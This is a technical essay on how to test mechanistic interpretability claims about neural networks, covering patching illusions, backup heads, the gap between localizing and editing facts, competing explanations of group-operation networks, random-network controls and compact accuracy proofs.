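A person can find a direction that changes a model's behaviour without knowing why it works. Joshi and colleagues call such a direction a control handle. It may mix several concepts, other directions may have the same effect, and it may rely on a shortcut that the model doesn't normally use. So finding a direction that makes a model more honest doesn't establish that the model has an internal variable for honesty.

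Suppose two engineers can each make a network that checks bracket nesting accept `())(`. The first silenced the neurons that detect early closing brackets, and the second found a direction by trial and error. The first predicts that her change will also make the network accept `)(()`, which has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, but that it will still reject `(()`, which doesn't. The second can't predict what else his direction will do. If it just pushes every answer towards yes, the network will now accept `(()` as well. His test on one string would not have revealed this.

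A fair test therefore requires the person to predict in writing, before the intervention, which behaviours will change, by how much at a given strength of intervention, and which will stay the same. Someone who has only found a way to control the model will struggle to predict what stays the same. As with forecasts of ordinary behaviour, the predictions also have to beat a baseline. Somebody who has seen how intervening on a direction changes the model's behaviour on fifty prompts can probably guess the effect on the fifty-first without knowing anything about the internals.

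Even a correct prediction about an intervention can mislead. Researchers have found several ways in which this happens.

### A patch that opens an unused route

Makelov and colleagues describe one of them in a network small enough to check by hand. The network returns whatever number *x* it is given. Its three hidden neurons hold *x*, 0 and *x*, and its output is the sum of their values, weighted by 0, 2 and 1. The first neuron is disconnected because its weight is zero. The second is dormant because its value is always 0, though changing that value would change the output. Only the third carries *x* to the output.

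In a run with *x* = 1, the hidden neurons hold (1, 0, 1). Patching in the third neuron's value from a run with *x* = 5 gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Patching instead along the direction that weights the first two neurons equally raises their sum from 1 to 5. The patch splits the increase evenly between them, giving (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that this direction carries *x*, but in an ordinary run neither neuron contributes to the output.

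Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. The task is to finish a sentence that names two people, Mary and John, and then says that John gave something to somebody. The model correctly fills in "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Earlier research had found attention heads that pass on whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carries this information, both in the residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its results) and in an MLP layer (a block of neurons that works on each token separately). Earlier research suggested that this MLP layer contributes almost nothing to the task.

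Each patch was scored by the percentage by which it reduced the model's preference for the correct name, measured on a logarithmic scale. A reduction of 100 per cent removes the preference, and a larger one means the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | Reduction in preference | Answers that switched to the wrong name |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
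| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream at that point | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Patching the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. It should have weakened that preference if the MLP direction carried the information. Most of the direction's effect also vanished without the part of it that cannot influence the output. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction after replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, so the existence of such a direction is weak evidence of what the layer has learned.

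Wu and colleagues, who include developers of distributed alignment search, object to calling this an illusion. They regard it as an ordinary fact about the geometry of activations and argue that removing the disconnected part of a direction can make a good direction fail. In the three-neuron network, they apply this check to the third neuron and get an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The output is low because removing part of the direction shortens it, and they do not stretch it back to full length. Restoring the length gives 5, but the misleading direction then passes as well. Either way, the check gives no reason to prefer the good direction in this network, where only one combination of the hidden numbers affects the output. In GPT-2's MLP layer hundreds of combinations do, so the toy case doesn't settle how well the check works there.

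Their objection to the evidence from GPT-2 is stronger. Patching the MLP direction changed only 4.2 per cent of the answers, which they interpret as a failure to find anything. They point out that a large relative drop in preference can come from a very small change in probability. If a model gives one of two names a probability of 50.5 per cent before the patch and 50.25 per cent after it, the model has lost about half its preference. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that models often spread a signal over several parts, and that patching three parts that each removed half of the preference would together reverse it.

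The two groups disagree more about terminology than about what to believe. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment, they got an accuracy of 70 per cent in the residual stream and 4 per cent in the MLP layer, and neither group would say that the MLP layer holds the position of the name. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer might contain two real signals that normally cancel out, and that a patch along one direction would separate them. They think this unlikely, because such directions should turn up in almost any MLP layer that lies between two communicating parts of a model.

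### Parts that stand in for each other

An ablation that has no visible effect can also be misleading. Later parts of a model sometimes make up for the loss of an earlier one, so a researcher may wrongly conclude that the ablated part did nothing. Makelov and colleagues cite a 2023 study by McGrath and others that found this in large language models. In the task with Mary and John, some heads in GPT-2 are called backup name movers because they act somewhat like the heads that copy the correct name.

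Suppose head A adds 3 points to the score for "Mary", and head B adds 3 points only if A adds nothing. Ablating either head alone leaves the score unchanged, but ablating both lowers it by 3 points. A researcher who knows that B backs up A can predict all three results. One who has only found A would expect ablating A to lower the score, and might abandon a correct account of A when it didn't.

Backups also limit what a successful patch can establish. According to Joshi and colleagues, patching a part shows that changing it is sufficient to change the behaviour. Papers often then call the part "the mechanism", which implies that the behaviour depends on it and that nothing else does the same job. Joshi and colleagues endorse other researchers' recommendation to test in both directions, by restoring a part's normal activation in a disrupted run to see whether the behaviour returns, and by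 disrupting the part in a normal run to see whether the behaviour disappears. In the example with heads A and B, restoring A in a run where both are silent would bring back the 3 points, but disrupting A in a normal run would change nothing, so the two tests together would at least show that something else is involved.

### Where a model holds a fact and where one can change it

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the plausible idea that someone who knows where a model stores a fact also knows where to change it. They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a language model with six billion weights, could complete correctly.

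The researchers located each fact by causal tracing, a form of patching. In one example, the model completed "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the words "The Space Needle" reduced this to 0.001. They then restored the original activations in a few neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much of the lost probability returned. The fact seems to be in the layers that brought back the most.

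They then used an editing method called ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a false answer. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the false answer's probability it achieved. If the assumption were right, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing found the fact.

At layer 6, the method's usual target, the correlation between tracing and success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. These figures call for some caution because edits scored above 96 per cent on average in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues report similar results with other editing methods, measures of success and models.

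They also tried a task closer to tracing, in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite the noise. On this task, the tracing results had some relation to the edit's success, but the choice of layer still mattered far more.

Researchers use tracing to look for activations that restore a fact, but to edit the fact they only need a place where new weights can override it. An engineer could make the hand-made bracket network accept every string by changing its last step, even though the counting happens earlier. Makelov and colleagues suggest how this could happen in language models. They show that edits like ROME's closely resemble a patch along a single direction, and that such a patch can work through a dormant route in a layer that has nothing to do with the fact.

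A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the editor knew where the fact was. The result counts against a researcher's claim that she can use her account of where a fact is stored to predict where to edit, because that prediction failed. The result does not discredit tracing as a way of finding where information passes through a model.

### A mapping that fits almost anything

Tests of causal abstraction depend on the mapping between the network and the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping may be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that performs it, given four further assumptions:

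- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations would lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The result is possible because a complicated enough mapping can carry out the algorithm itself. If every input produces different activations, the mapping can identify the input from them, compute what the algorithm would do after a swap, and choose activations that make the network give that output. Like the table that predicts everything, such a mapping can give perfect answers without describing how the network gets its own.

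Geiger and colleagues compare the proof to older philosophical arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that if computation is defined loosely enough, a physical object trivially counts as running a program.

Sutter and colleagues also trained such mappings on the task with two names, using Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task. Yet a flexible mapping reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100 per cent on untrained models of every size, whose weights were still random. The proof doesn't cover the untrained models, because they can't do the task. In a small network for comparing pairs, also with random weights, flexible mappings scored over 80 per cent.

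Flexible mappings also erased differences between layers. With mappings that could only rotate the activations, the comparison algorithm fitted the early layers of a trained network well and the third layer much worse, so a researcher might have concluded that the network computes the intermediate results early. With flexible mappings, the algorithm fitted every layer almost perfectly.

The trained mappings failed, however, for an algorithm that copies the first object and then works out the answer. Their accuracy stayed near 50 per cent, no better than guessing. Sutter and colleagues think their mappings were not powerful enough in this case.

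### Limiting the mapping and testing it on new inputs

The obvious response is to allow only simple mappings, such as rotations, and the same experiments give some support for this. The largest Pythia model began to master the task with two names after about 3,000 steps of training. The simple mapping's accuracy rose roughly in line with the model's performance, while the most flexible mapping was nearly perfect throughout. A test that gives the same score to a trained model and a random one can't be measuring what the model has learned, so every claim of this kind should include the test's score on a model with random weights.

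Nobody has shown that networks must hold information in a form that a rotation can reveal. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that don't hold it this way. A researcher who allows only simple mappings may miss a real variable in such a network, but allowing complicated mappings risks finding a variable that isn't there. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards simple mappings but cannot give a formal reason.

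Geiger and colleagues propose a different requirement. They accept that a network implements, in a minimal sense, every algorithm that some mapping fits, because the mapping would let someone control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that this makes the algorithm a good explanation. People almost always want to know what a network will do with inputs they have not tried, or after more training, rather than understand a fixed list of its behaviours at one moment. A mapping counts as an explanation to the extent that it helps them predict this.

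If a direction in a network stands for "these two match", swapping values along it should also work for new kinds of object, without anyone adjusting the direction. Similarly, a child who has learned to compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces by checking whether each pair matches should also manage when arrows pointing up or down replace the faces.

Sutter and colleagues' mapping failed a test like this. When they trained it on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. It had performed well on new sentences only when the names in them had appeared in its training data.

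Makelov and colleagues, by contrast, tested their directions on sentences with new names, objects and places, and the misleading direction in the MLP layer kept its effect. Success on new inputs therefore rules out a mapping that memorised its examples, but not a dormant route.

### Which causal claim the evidence supports

Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers say exactly which causal question they have answered. They use computer scientist Judea Pearl's scheme, which separates observing that two things go together, finding the average effect of changing one, and saying what would have happened in a particular case if one had been different. Their main example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

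| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict whether the model refuses | One can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | Intervening here affects refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the only mechanism, and whether it works on new kinds of prompt |
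| A certain change would have made the model refuse one particular prompt | That change would have caused refusal in that run | Whether it would do so for other prompts |

A researcher can rerun the same prompt through a neural network with one activation changed, so the view that claims about particular cases are very hard to verify seems too pessimistic for simple cases. The hard part is deciding what else to hold fixed. If a backup head responds to the change, the result depends on whether she allows that response or holds the head's output fixed.

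In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the evidence behind them. About half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For example, papers described patching results with terms such as "encodes" or "the circuit". The figure depends on how one reads these terms, which some researchers use loosely. Joshi and colleagues do not conclude that the findings were wrong.

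Wording a claim more carefully takes little effort. An engineer who silences one neuron and sees the network accept `())(` can write "silencing this neuron makes the network accept this string". That would still be true if a colleague later found another neuron with the same effect, but "this is the neuron that detects early closing brackets" might not be.

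## Ruling out rival explanations and chance

A successful test supports an explanation only to the extent that the test would probably have failed if a rival explanation had been true, or if the weights had been random and there had been nothing to explain. Suppose an engineer thinks a network classifies strings of brackets by checking how they nest. She predicts that silencing a certain neuron will ruin the network's accuracy, and it does. This is little evidence that the network checks nesting if silencing the neuron would also have ruined the accuracy of a network that only counts brackets.

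A researcher can test only the rival explanations she has thought of. In 2023, two groups of researchers published different explanations of the same kind of small network, and each supported its explanation with interventions.

### Matrices or cosets

The networks had learned to combine elements of a group. A group is a set with a rule for combining any two elements into a third, such as the hours on a clock, where 9 plus 5 is 2. One element must change nothing (zero hours), every element must have another that undoes it, and bracketing a chain of combinations differently must not change the result.

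The order of the two hours doesn't matter on a clock, but order does matter in some other groups. If three cards are laid out as ABC, swapping the first two and then the last two gives BCA, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives CAB. The six possible rearrangements of three cards form a group, and so do the 120 rearrangements of five cards, on which both research teams trained networks. The network receives two rearrangements and has to name the one that has the same effect as doing both in turn. Each neuron adds a number for one input to a number for the other and replaces a negative sum with zero. The last layer then scores each of the 120 possible answers.

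Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) concluded in *A Toy Model of Universality* that the networks multiply matrices, which are square grids of numbers. On a clock, each hour can be treated as a turn of 30 degrees and written as a matrix. Multiplying the matrices for 9 and 5 gives a turn of 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. To score a possible answer, the network undoes that answer's turn and measures how close the result is to no turn. If three cards are placed at the corners of an equilateral triangle, every rearrangement rotates or reflects the triangle, so it can also be written as a matrix. A set of matrices that combine in the same way as the group's elements is called a representation. The networks for five cards mostly used a representation made of four-by-four matrices.

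Chughtai and colleagues found that the patterns two representations predict accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in one network's output scores. They could also recover the product of the two matrices from the network's activations. Removing the part of the activations that held the four-by-four product raised the network's loss, a measure of its error, from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.8 or so that guessing would give. Removing the parts that their explanation treated as noise did no harm.

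Stander, Yu and colleagues copied this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) but came to a different conclusion. They think the networks sort rearrangements into cosets, which are equal-sized classes such as "all the rearrangements that move the card in place 3 to place 1".

A version with three cards shows how a neuron could do this. The first rearrangement moves the card in place 3 to some place, and contributes −2, 0 or 2 to the neuron if that place is 1, 2 or 3 respectively. The second rearrangement fills place 1 with the card from some place, and contributes 2, 0 or −2 if that place is 1, 2 or 3. The sum is zero exactly when the two places are the same, meaning the card from place 3 has ended up in place 1. The neuron activates when the sum is positive, and a second neuron with the signs reversed activates when it is negative. When either is active, the network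 favours answers that put a different card in place 1, and enough such neurons together rule out every answer but one.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on five cards and 100 on six. In over 99 per cent of the neurons, the numbers varied less within the cosets of some sorting than overall, and in most neurons they hardly varied within a coset. Removing the neurons that didn't fit this pattern lowered the accuracy of only 2 of the 128 networks, to 98 and 99 per cent.

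### Tests that both explanations pass

Much of this evidence fits both explanations. Stander and colleagues proved that a network counting the cosets two rearrangements share can produce output scores that correlate with those the matrix explanation predicts. Both teams also found that the network failed when they removed the weights they considered important, but they removed largely the same weights and only described them differently. The removals showed that these weights mattered, which neither team doubted.

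Stander and colleagues therefore designed interventions to test the coset explanation specifically. For example, if the network depends on whether a sum is zero, reversing the signs of both inputs should not hurt its performance, but reversing only one should severely hurt it. They were most struck that the network's loss fell when they used the absolute value of each sum instead of replacing negative sums with zero. They called this "a very strange property" that the matrix explanation doesn't predict.

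Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) repeated these interventions on networks trained to add hours on a 53-hour clock, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*. Because 53 is prime, the only cosets are the full set of hours and each hour by itself, so the coset explanation can't be true of these networks.

| Change to the network | Accuracy, rearranging five cards | Accuracy, 53-hour clock |
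|---|---|---|
| No change | 99.99% | 99.55% |
| Swap the numbers for the two inputs | 1% | 3.85% |
| Reverse the signs for one input | 0% | 0% |
| Reverse the signs for both inputs | 100% | 99.69% |
| Use absolute values | 100% | 99.88% |
| Add noise that tends to raise the sums | 88% | 49.80% |
| Add noise that tends to lower the sums | 98% | 83.17% |

Every change affected both kinds of network in the same direction, so the results are weak evidence that a network uses cosets. Switching to absolute values reduced the loss on the clock too. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues explain that replacing negative sums with zero is the same as averaging each sum with its absolute value. The plain sums cancel out across the neurons, so switching to absolute values roughly doubles the activations that matter, which makes a network that is already right more confident.

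*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that networks trained on clock arithmetic use approximate cosets, which are looser classes that can exist even when exact cosets don't. If so, the interventions may have detected something that both kinds of network share, but they still couldn't show that a network uses exact cosets.

### How far the dispute is settled

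Wu, Jaburi and colleagues also found that both teams had described the neurons correctly. The triangle shows how this is possible. Each rearrangement of three cards has a matrix that moves the triangle's corners onto each other. Suppose a neuron's number for a rearrangement is the position, along some line, of one particular corner after the matrix has moved it. The number comes from a matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues said. It also depends only on where that corner lands, so it is the same for every rearrangement in a coset, as Stander and colleagues said. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proved that a neuron's weights have both properties exactly when they have this form. For five cards, the shape has five corners in four dimensions.

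The two teams had disagreed about how the neurons together produce an answer, and both explanations of this had gaps. Chughtai and colleagues had not explained how neurons that only add and discard negative sums could multiply matrices. The coset explanation allows many choices of numbers, including some that would make the network fail. In the unified explanation, every pair of corners has at least one neuron, and the five-cornered shape has 25 pairs. The neurons' combined score for a possible answer depends only on how that answer differs from the correct one.

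This also explains why Chughtai and colleagues found that networks learned one representation with four-by-four matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest shape for the rarer one has ten corners, so it needs 100 neurons, compared with 25 for the more common one. Across all the representations, how often networks learn each one follows the number of corners, not the size of the matrices.

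To check the unified explanation, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to use it to prove a minimum accuracy for each of 100 networks, a method explained in the next section. They could guarantee at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of the networks, but nothing for about half. Many of that half differed from the explanation, for example because neurons that should have measured along the same line did not. The coset explanation gave no useful guarantee for any network. They acknowledge that this isn't strong evidence against it, because their way of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

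Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) write in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that this third paper showed both earlier ones to be partially correct. That is a fair summary for the neurons. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the whole networks they examined, although all of those networks have the properties that the two earlier teams reported.

Later theory supports part of the unified explanation. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied a similar network that squares each sum instead of discarding negative ones. They proved that, in an idealised form of training on all possible pairs, each neuron almost certainly ends up with a single basic representation, and its input and output weights line up as Wu, Jaburi and colleagues had observed. But *Math for AI safety*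 (2026) still lists the question of which representations a network will learn as an open problem, since these vary between training runs that differ only in their random starting point.

### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

Researchers can compare two explanations in detail, but there may be many more that nobody has proposed. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested identifiability, or whether the evidence singles out one explanation. They counted the possible explanations in networks small enough for a computer to search thoroughly.

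Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each that computes "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Several combinations of simpler logical steps can compute this. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues searched for explanations of a network in the two usual ways. They first looked for circuits that give every answer correctly when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. They then assigned each neuron in a circuit a logical step that fitted its activations. There were 535.8 ways to do this per circuit on average, or about 45,500 explanations in total. In the second search, they started with two algorithms and looked for places in the network that could hold the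 intermediate results. They found 159 mappings that passed every interchange intervention, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the search that began with circuits and from 8 to 3,700 in the one that began with algorithms. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Selecting for simplicity still left more than one explanation.

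The explanations disagree less than these totals suggest, because many are nearly identical. Méloux, Portet and colleagues list 24 interpretations of one circuit in another network of the same size. Two of these differ only in what the last neuron would do if the two neurons before it were both low. None of the four possible inputs makes both of those neurons low, so ordinary runs can't separate the two interpretations. A researcher could instead set both neurons low and look at the output.

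The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss, since they had already passed intervention tests. Their implications for language models are less clear. Networks that had to learn up to four logical tasks at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, and a large model has many tasks to learn. But a bigger network that tells handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers. Méloux, Portet and colleagues say that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models needs to show why.

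### Whether several explanations can all be true

One could object that a network can have more than one correct explanation. "It accepts strings with equal counts", "it keeps a running balance" and "these neurons add up the inputs" can all be true of the same bracket classifier, because they describe it at different levels. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but give the same predictions.

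This is right, but it doesn't cover most of the cases above. Méloux, Portet and colleagues compared only explanations of the same behaviour at the same level of detail. Two such explanations conflict if they give different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

Some of the conflicts come from the wording. If a network has a backup route, two circuits can each produce the behaviour, so neither is "the circuit" for it. Méloux, Portet and colleagues quote several well-known papers that refer to "the circuit" without ruling out others.

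*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by some of the same researchers, suggests a way to allow for different levels without accepting every explanation. It asks researchers to specify which questions an explanation should answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error over those questions. People can choose different questions for different purposes, but once they have chosen, it is a matter of fact which explanation does best, or whether several tie.

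For the bracket classifier, the counting and nesting explanations fit equally well until the tests include strings like `())(`, and the running-balance and two-tally explanations fit equally well until the tests include interventions. If two explanations still fit equally well when the engineer stops testing, she should report both. If no possible input or intervention could separate them, people who want to predict or control the network can use either. But she needs an argument that no such test exists, because her own tests may have missed it.

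### A dead salmon and a random network

An explanation with no serious rival may also describe a pattern that arose by chance. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found regions of its brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis had run a very large number of statistical tests without correcting for their number. A researcher who tests 1,000 activations unrelated to the behaviour she is studying, and accepts any result that chance would produce at most 5 per cent of the time, should expect about 50 false discoveries.

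Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues produced a similar result with Google's language model BERT. They gave it random weights, so it had learned nothing, and ran 300 film reviews through it. Several patterns in its activations correlated with whether a review was positive or negative, and a simple probe predicted this better than chance. A network with random weights still passes on information about which words are in the text, and a probe can learn that some words are more common in bad reviews. Earlier sections described random networks that yielded readable features and well-fitting algorithms. Researchers have reported the same problem with maps of which parts of an image matter to a model.

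Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues recommend applying the same method to copies of the network with randomised weights, and treating the results as what to expect if there were nothing to find. Suppose a probe is right 85 per cent of the time on a trained network, where guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. On 99 randomised copies it averages 66 per cent and never exceeds 72. The gain that could reflect training is the 19 points above the copies' average, not the 35 points above guessing. If the trained network were no different from the copies, it would come first out of the 100 only 1 per cent of the time. When Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues ran a formal version of this test on probes, some discoveries disappeared and many of the remaining effects were much smaller.

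They rightly call this "a very low bar". Beating a random network shows that training produced something, but both explanations of the card networks would pass easily. The 53-hour clock networks were a harder control because they had learned a task well and the coset explanation was known to be false of them. An engineer who thinks a bracket classifier checks nesting could make a similar control by building a network that counts brackets and running her whole analysis on it. If she finds "early closing bracket" neurons there too, her method gives that result whether or not such neurons exist.

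### Saying in advance what would count against the explanation

A researcher who looks at her results before stating a hypothesis can usually fit them to her explanation. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) criticised interpretability work for building intuitions instead of stating hypotheses that a test could refute. Pictures of what activates a neuron, for example, may help people think about a model without committing them to any claim about it. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) take up this criticism in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* and argue that claims about a model's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They say that repairing a fault by changing a feature requires a feature that stays the same across contexts, interventions with predictable effects, and clear criteria for success or failure. They think many current explanations do not meet these requirements.

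In their translation example, a model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish as "El doctor perdió un estetoscopio". The English doesn't say whether the doctor is a man or a woman, but the Spanish has to, and the model used the masculine. Suppose an auditor finds a neuron that causes this choice and says it detects doctors, so the model assumes that doctors are men. In a simplified set of training data where all the doctors are men and all the men are doctors, the neuron's activations fit this claim perfectly. But they would fit equally well if the neuron detected men, and a neuron that detects a gender stated in the text would not be evidence of bias.

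The auditor can separate these claims with sentences about women who are doctors and men who are not. She should write down beforehand that the neuron will be active only for the women if it detects doctors, and only for the men if it detects men. If it is active for both, she can't decide that she meant "doctors or men" all along. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues also suggest that the field adopt preregistration, which psychologists turned to after many of their published findings failed to replicate.

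A useful preregistration in interpretability would state what each rival explanation predicts, as well as the favoured one. In the card networks, for instance, swapping the two inputs' numbers should ruin any network for which input order matters, whatever algorithm it uses. Writing down that prediction would have shown before the experiment that the result couldn't favour the coset explanation.

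Lan and colleagues propose a public platform to make it routine for other people to check such things. Researchers would post replications, failed results and criticisms of published work, and the community would gradually turn good practice into guidelines. Auditors could then trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. The first guidelines are to test explanations on new data, use random or complete samples instead of chosen examples, report failures, compare with random networks, and intervene as well as observe.

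These checks would catch many weak claims, but they might not have caught the problem with the card networks. Stander and colleagues tested every possible input on 128 networks and intervened in several ways. Chughtai and colleagues repeated their analysis on seven groups and two network designs, and ran ablations. The weakness was exposed by an experiment on networks for which one of the explanations had to be false, and somebody had to know enough mathematics to think of that experiment. Lan and colleagues themselves warn against treating guidelines as a definitive checklist. An auditor could also ask whether anybody has run the same tests on a network that works in some other way.

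## Estimates and proofs derived from the explanation

An engineer who understands the hand-made counting network can work out how it treats every string of up to twenty brackets without running it. She only has to check that all twenty of its neuron's weights equal 1, because the neuron then computes the final balance and the network follows the counting rule. Without that understanding, she would have to run the network on all 2,097,150 strings to be equally sure.

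Some researchers have turned this saving into a test of how accurately one can calculate a network's performance from an explanation of it, and how much computation that takes. This is stricter than most tests because the calculation has to account for every part of the network that affects the result. For example, a researcher can say that an attention head "copies the largest number" without mentioning that it copies some numbers badly, but she has to account for those errors to calculate the network's accuracy.

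### Short proofs of accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and the networks were right on 99.92 per cent of inputs on average. Each network has a single attention head, which gives every number about 3.4 times the weight of the next lower whole number and copies what it attends to into the output. On the input 5, 9, 40, 12, nearly all the attention goes to 40.

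A proof of accuracy here consists of a calculation on the network's weights that produces a number, and a mathematical argument that, for any network of this design, the number can't be higher than the network's real accuracy. Running the network on all 16,777,216 inputs gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations. Someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee nearly the same accuracy with a much shorter calculation. Proofs that do this are called compact.

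Gross and colleagues wrote 102 versions of the proof. One uses the fact that the head blends what it copies. From this, they showed that the network must answer 40 on the input 5, 9, 40, 12 if it answers 40 on certain simpler lists, such as 5, 5, 40, 12 and 9, 9, 40, 12. These lists keep the input's largest and last numbers and contain at most one other value. There are far fewer simple lists than inputs, so checking them takes about four million times less arithmetic than checking every input. Even shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that the attention a number receives depends almost entirely on its size.

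| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Also use how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without one algebraic trick | 2 million | 34.9% |

The guarantee weakens as the proof gets shorter because the researchers must assume the worst about whatever their explanation leaves out. They give the unexplained parts the most harmful values possible, rather than the neutral values used in an ordinary ablation.

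A great advantage of this test over those in earlier sections is that a false explanation can't produce a guarantee that is too high, because the argument holds for every network of that design, including those that work in some other way. A false explanation can only produce a guarantee that is too low to be useful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that this test can be applied to an explanation regardless of how someone arrived at it, and that a more precise explanation allows a tighter guarantee.

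A low guarantee is much harder to interpret. The last two rows of the table use the same explanation of the same networks, and differ by a piece of algebra that doubles the guarantee. The test therefore measures the researchers' skill at writing proofs as well as their understanding. Some evidence suggests that understanding matters separately. Several of the short proofs treat the head's attention as depending on size alone, which is more accurate for some of the 151 networks than for others. For a given proof length, the guarantees tended to be higher for the networks that fitted this description better, though the relationship was loose.

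### Small errors that add up

The trained networks never match their explanations exactly, and a proof must allow for the differences. Suppose the weights of the bracket-counting neuron are only close to 1, and the network accepts a string when the sum lies between −0.5 and 0.5. If every weight is within 0.02 of 1, the sum for twenty brackets can be off by at most 0.4, so the proof still works. If the engineer knows only that every weight is within 0.04 of 1, the sum could be off by 0.8 and her proof fails. In practice some weights would be too high and others too low, so the errors would largely cancel, but she can't use this in a proof unless she can show it.

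Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with a single attention head. They simplified each of the matrices that determine its attention and assumed that the resulting small errors combine in the worst possible way. This gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. Errors have more chances to build up in models with more layers.

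Researchers have since applied the method to the group-operation networks of the previous section, again writing the proofs by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate writing the proofs. A crosscoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but describes the activations of many layers with one set of features. A general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof would work for any model that has a crosscoder. The paper's recipe treats each neuron as if it responded only to its strongest feature and counts the influence of all other features as error.

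For a language model with 33 million weights that writes simple stories, this error was too large to guarantee anything useful about the whole model, though the method gave informative results for single layers. In an ordinary crosscoder, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron in one layer preserved 10 per cent of the performance that all the features together recovered. In a crosscoder trained to reduce interactions between features, the figure was 63 per cent, so more than a third of the recovered performance still depended on combinations of features.

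### Estimates instead of guarantees

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that funded Gross and colleagues' project, doubts that proofs will ever work for large networks. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* argues that proof is too strict a standard, because a proof must allow for every way the parts of a network might interact, including ways irrelevant to its behaviour. Showing that a pattern is absent is hard in mathematics generally. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, though mathematicians expect it because the digits show no sign of a pattern.

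ARC proposes to accept a best guess that assumes there is no structure beyond what the explanation points out, and to revise it if someone discovers more. ARC now calls this a mechanistic estimate. It made such estimates for the networks that pick the largest of four numbers, and they came much closer to the networks' real accuracy than the proofs had.

Such estimates could be most useful for events too rare to observe. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example in which a detector classifies a model's output as catastrophic only if three conditions all hold. Each holds with a probability of one in a million. If someone knows from the structure of the model and the detector that the conditions are independent, she can multiply the probabilities:

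10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

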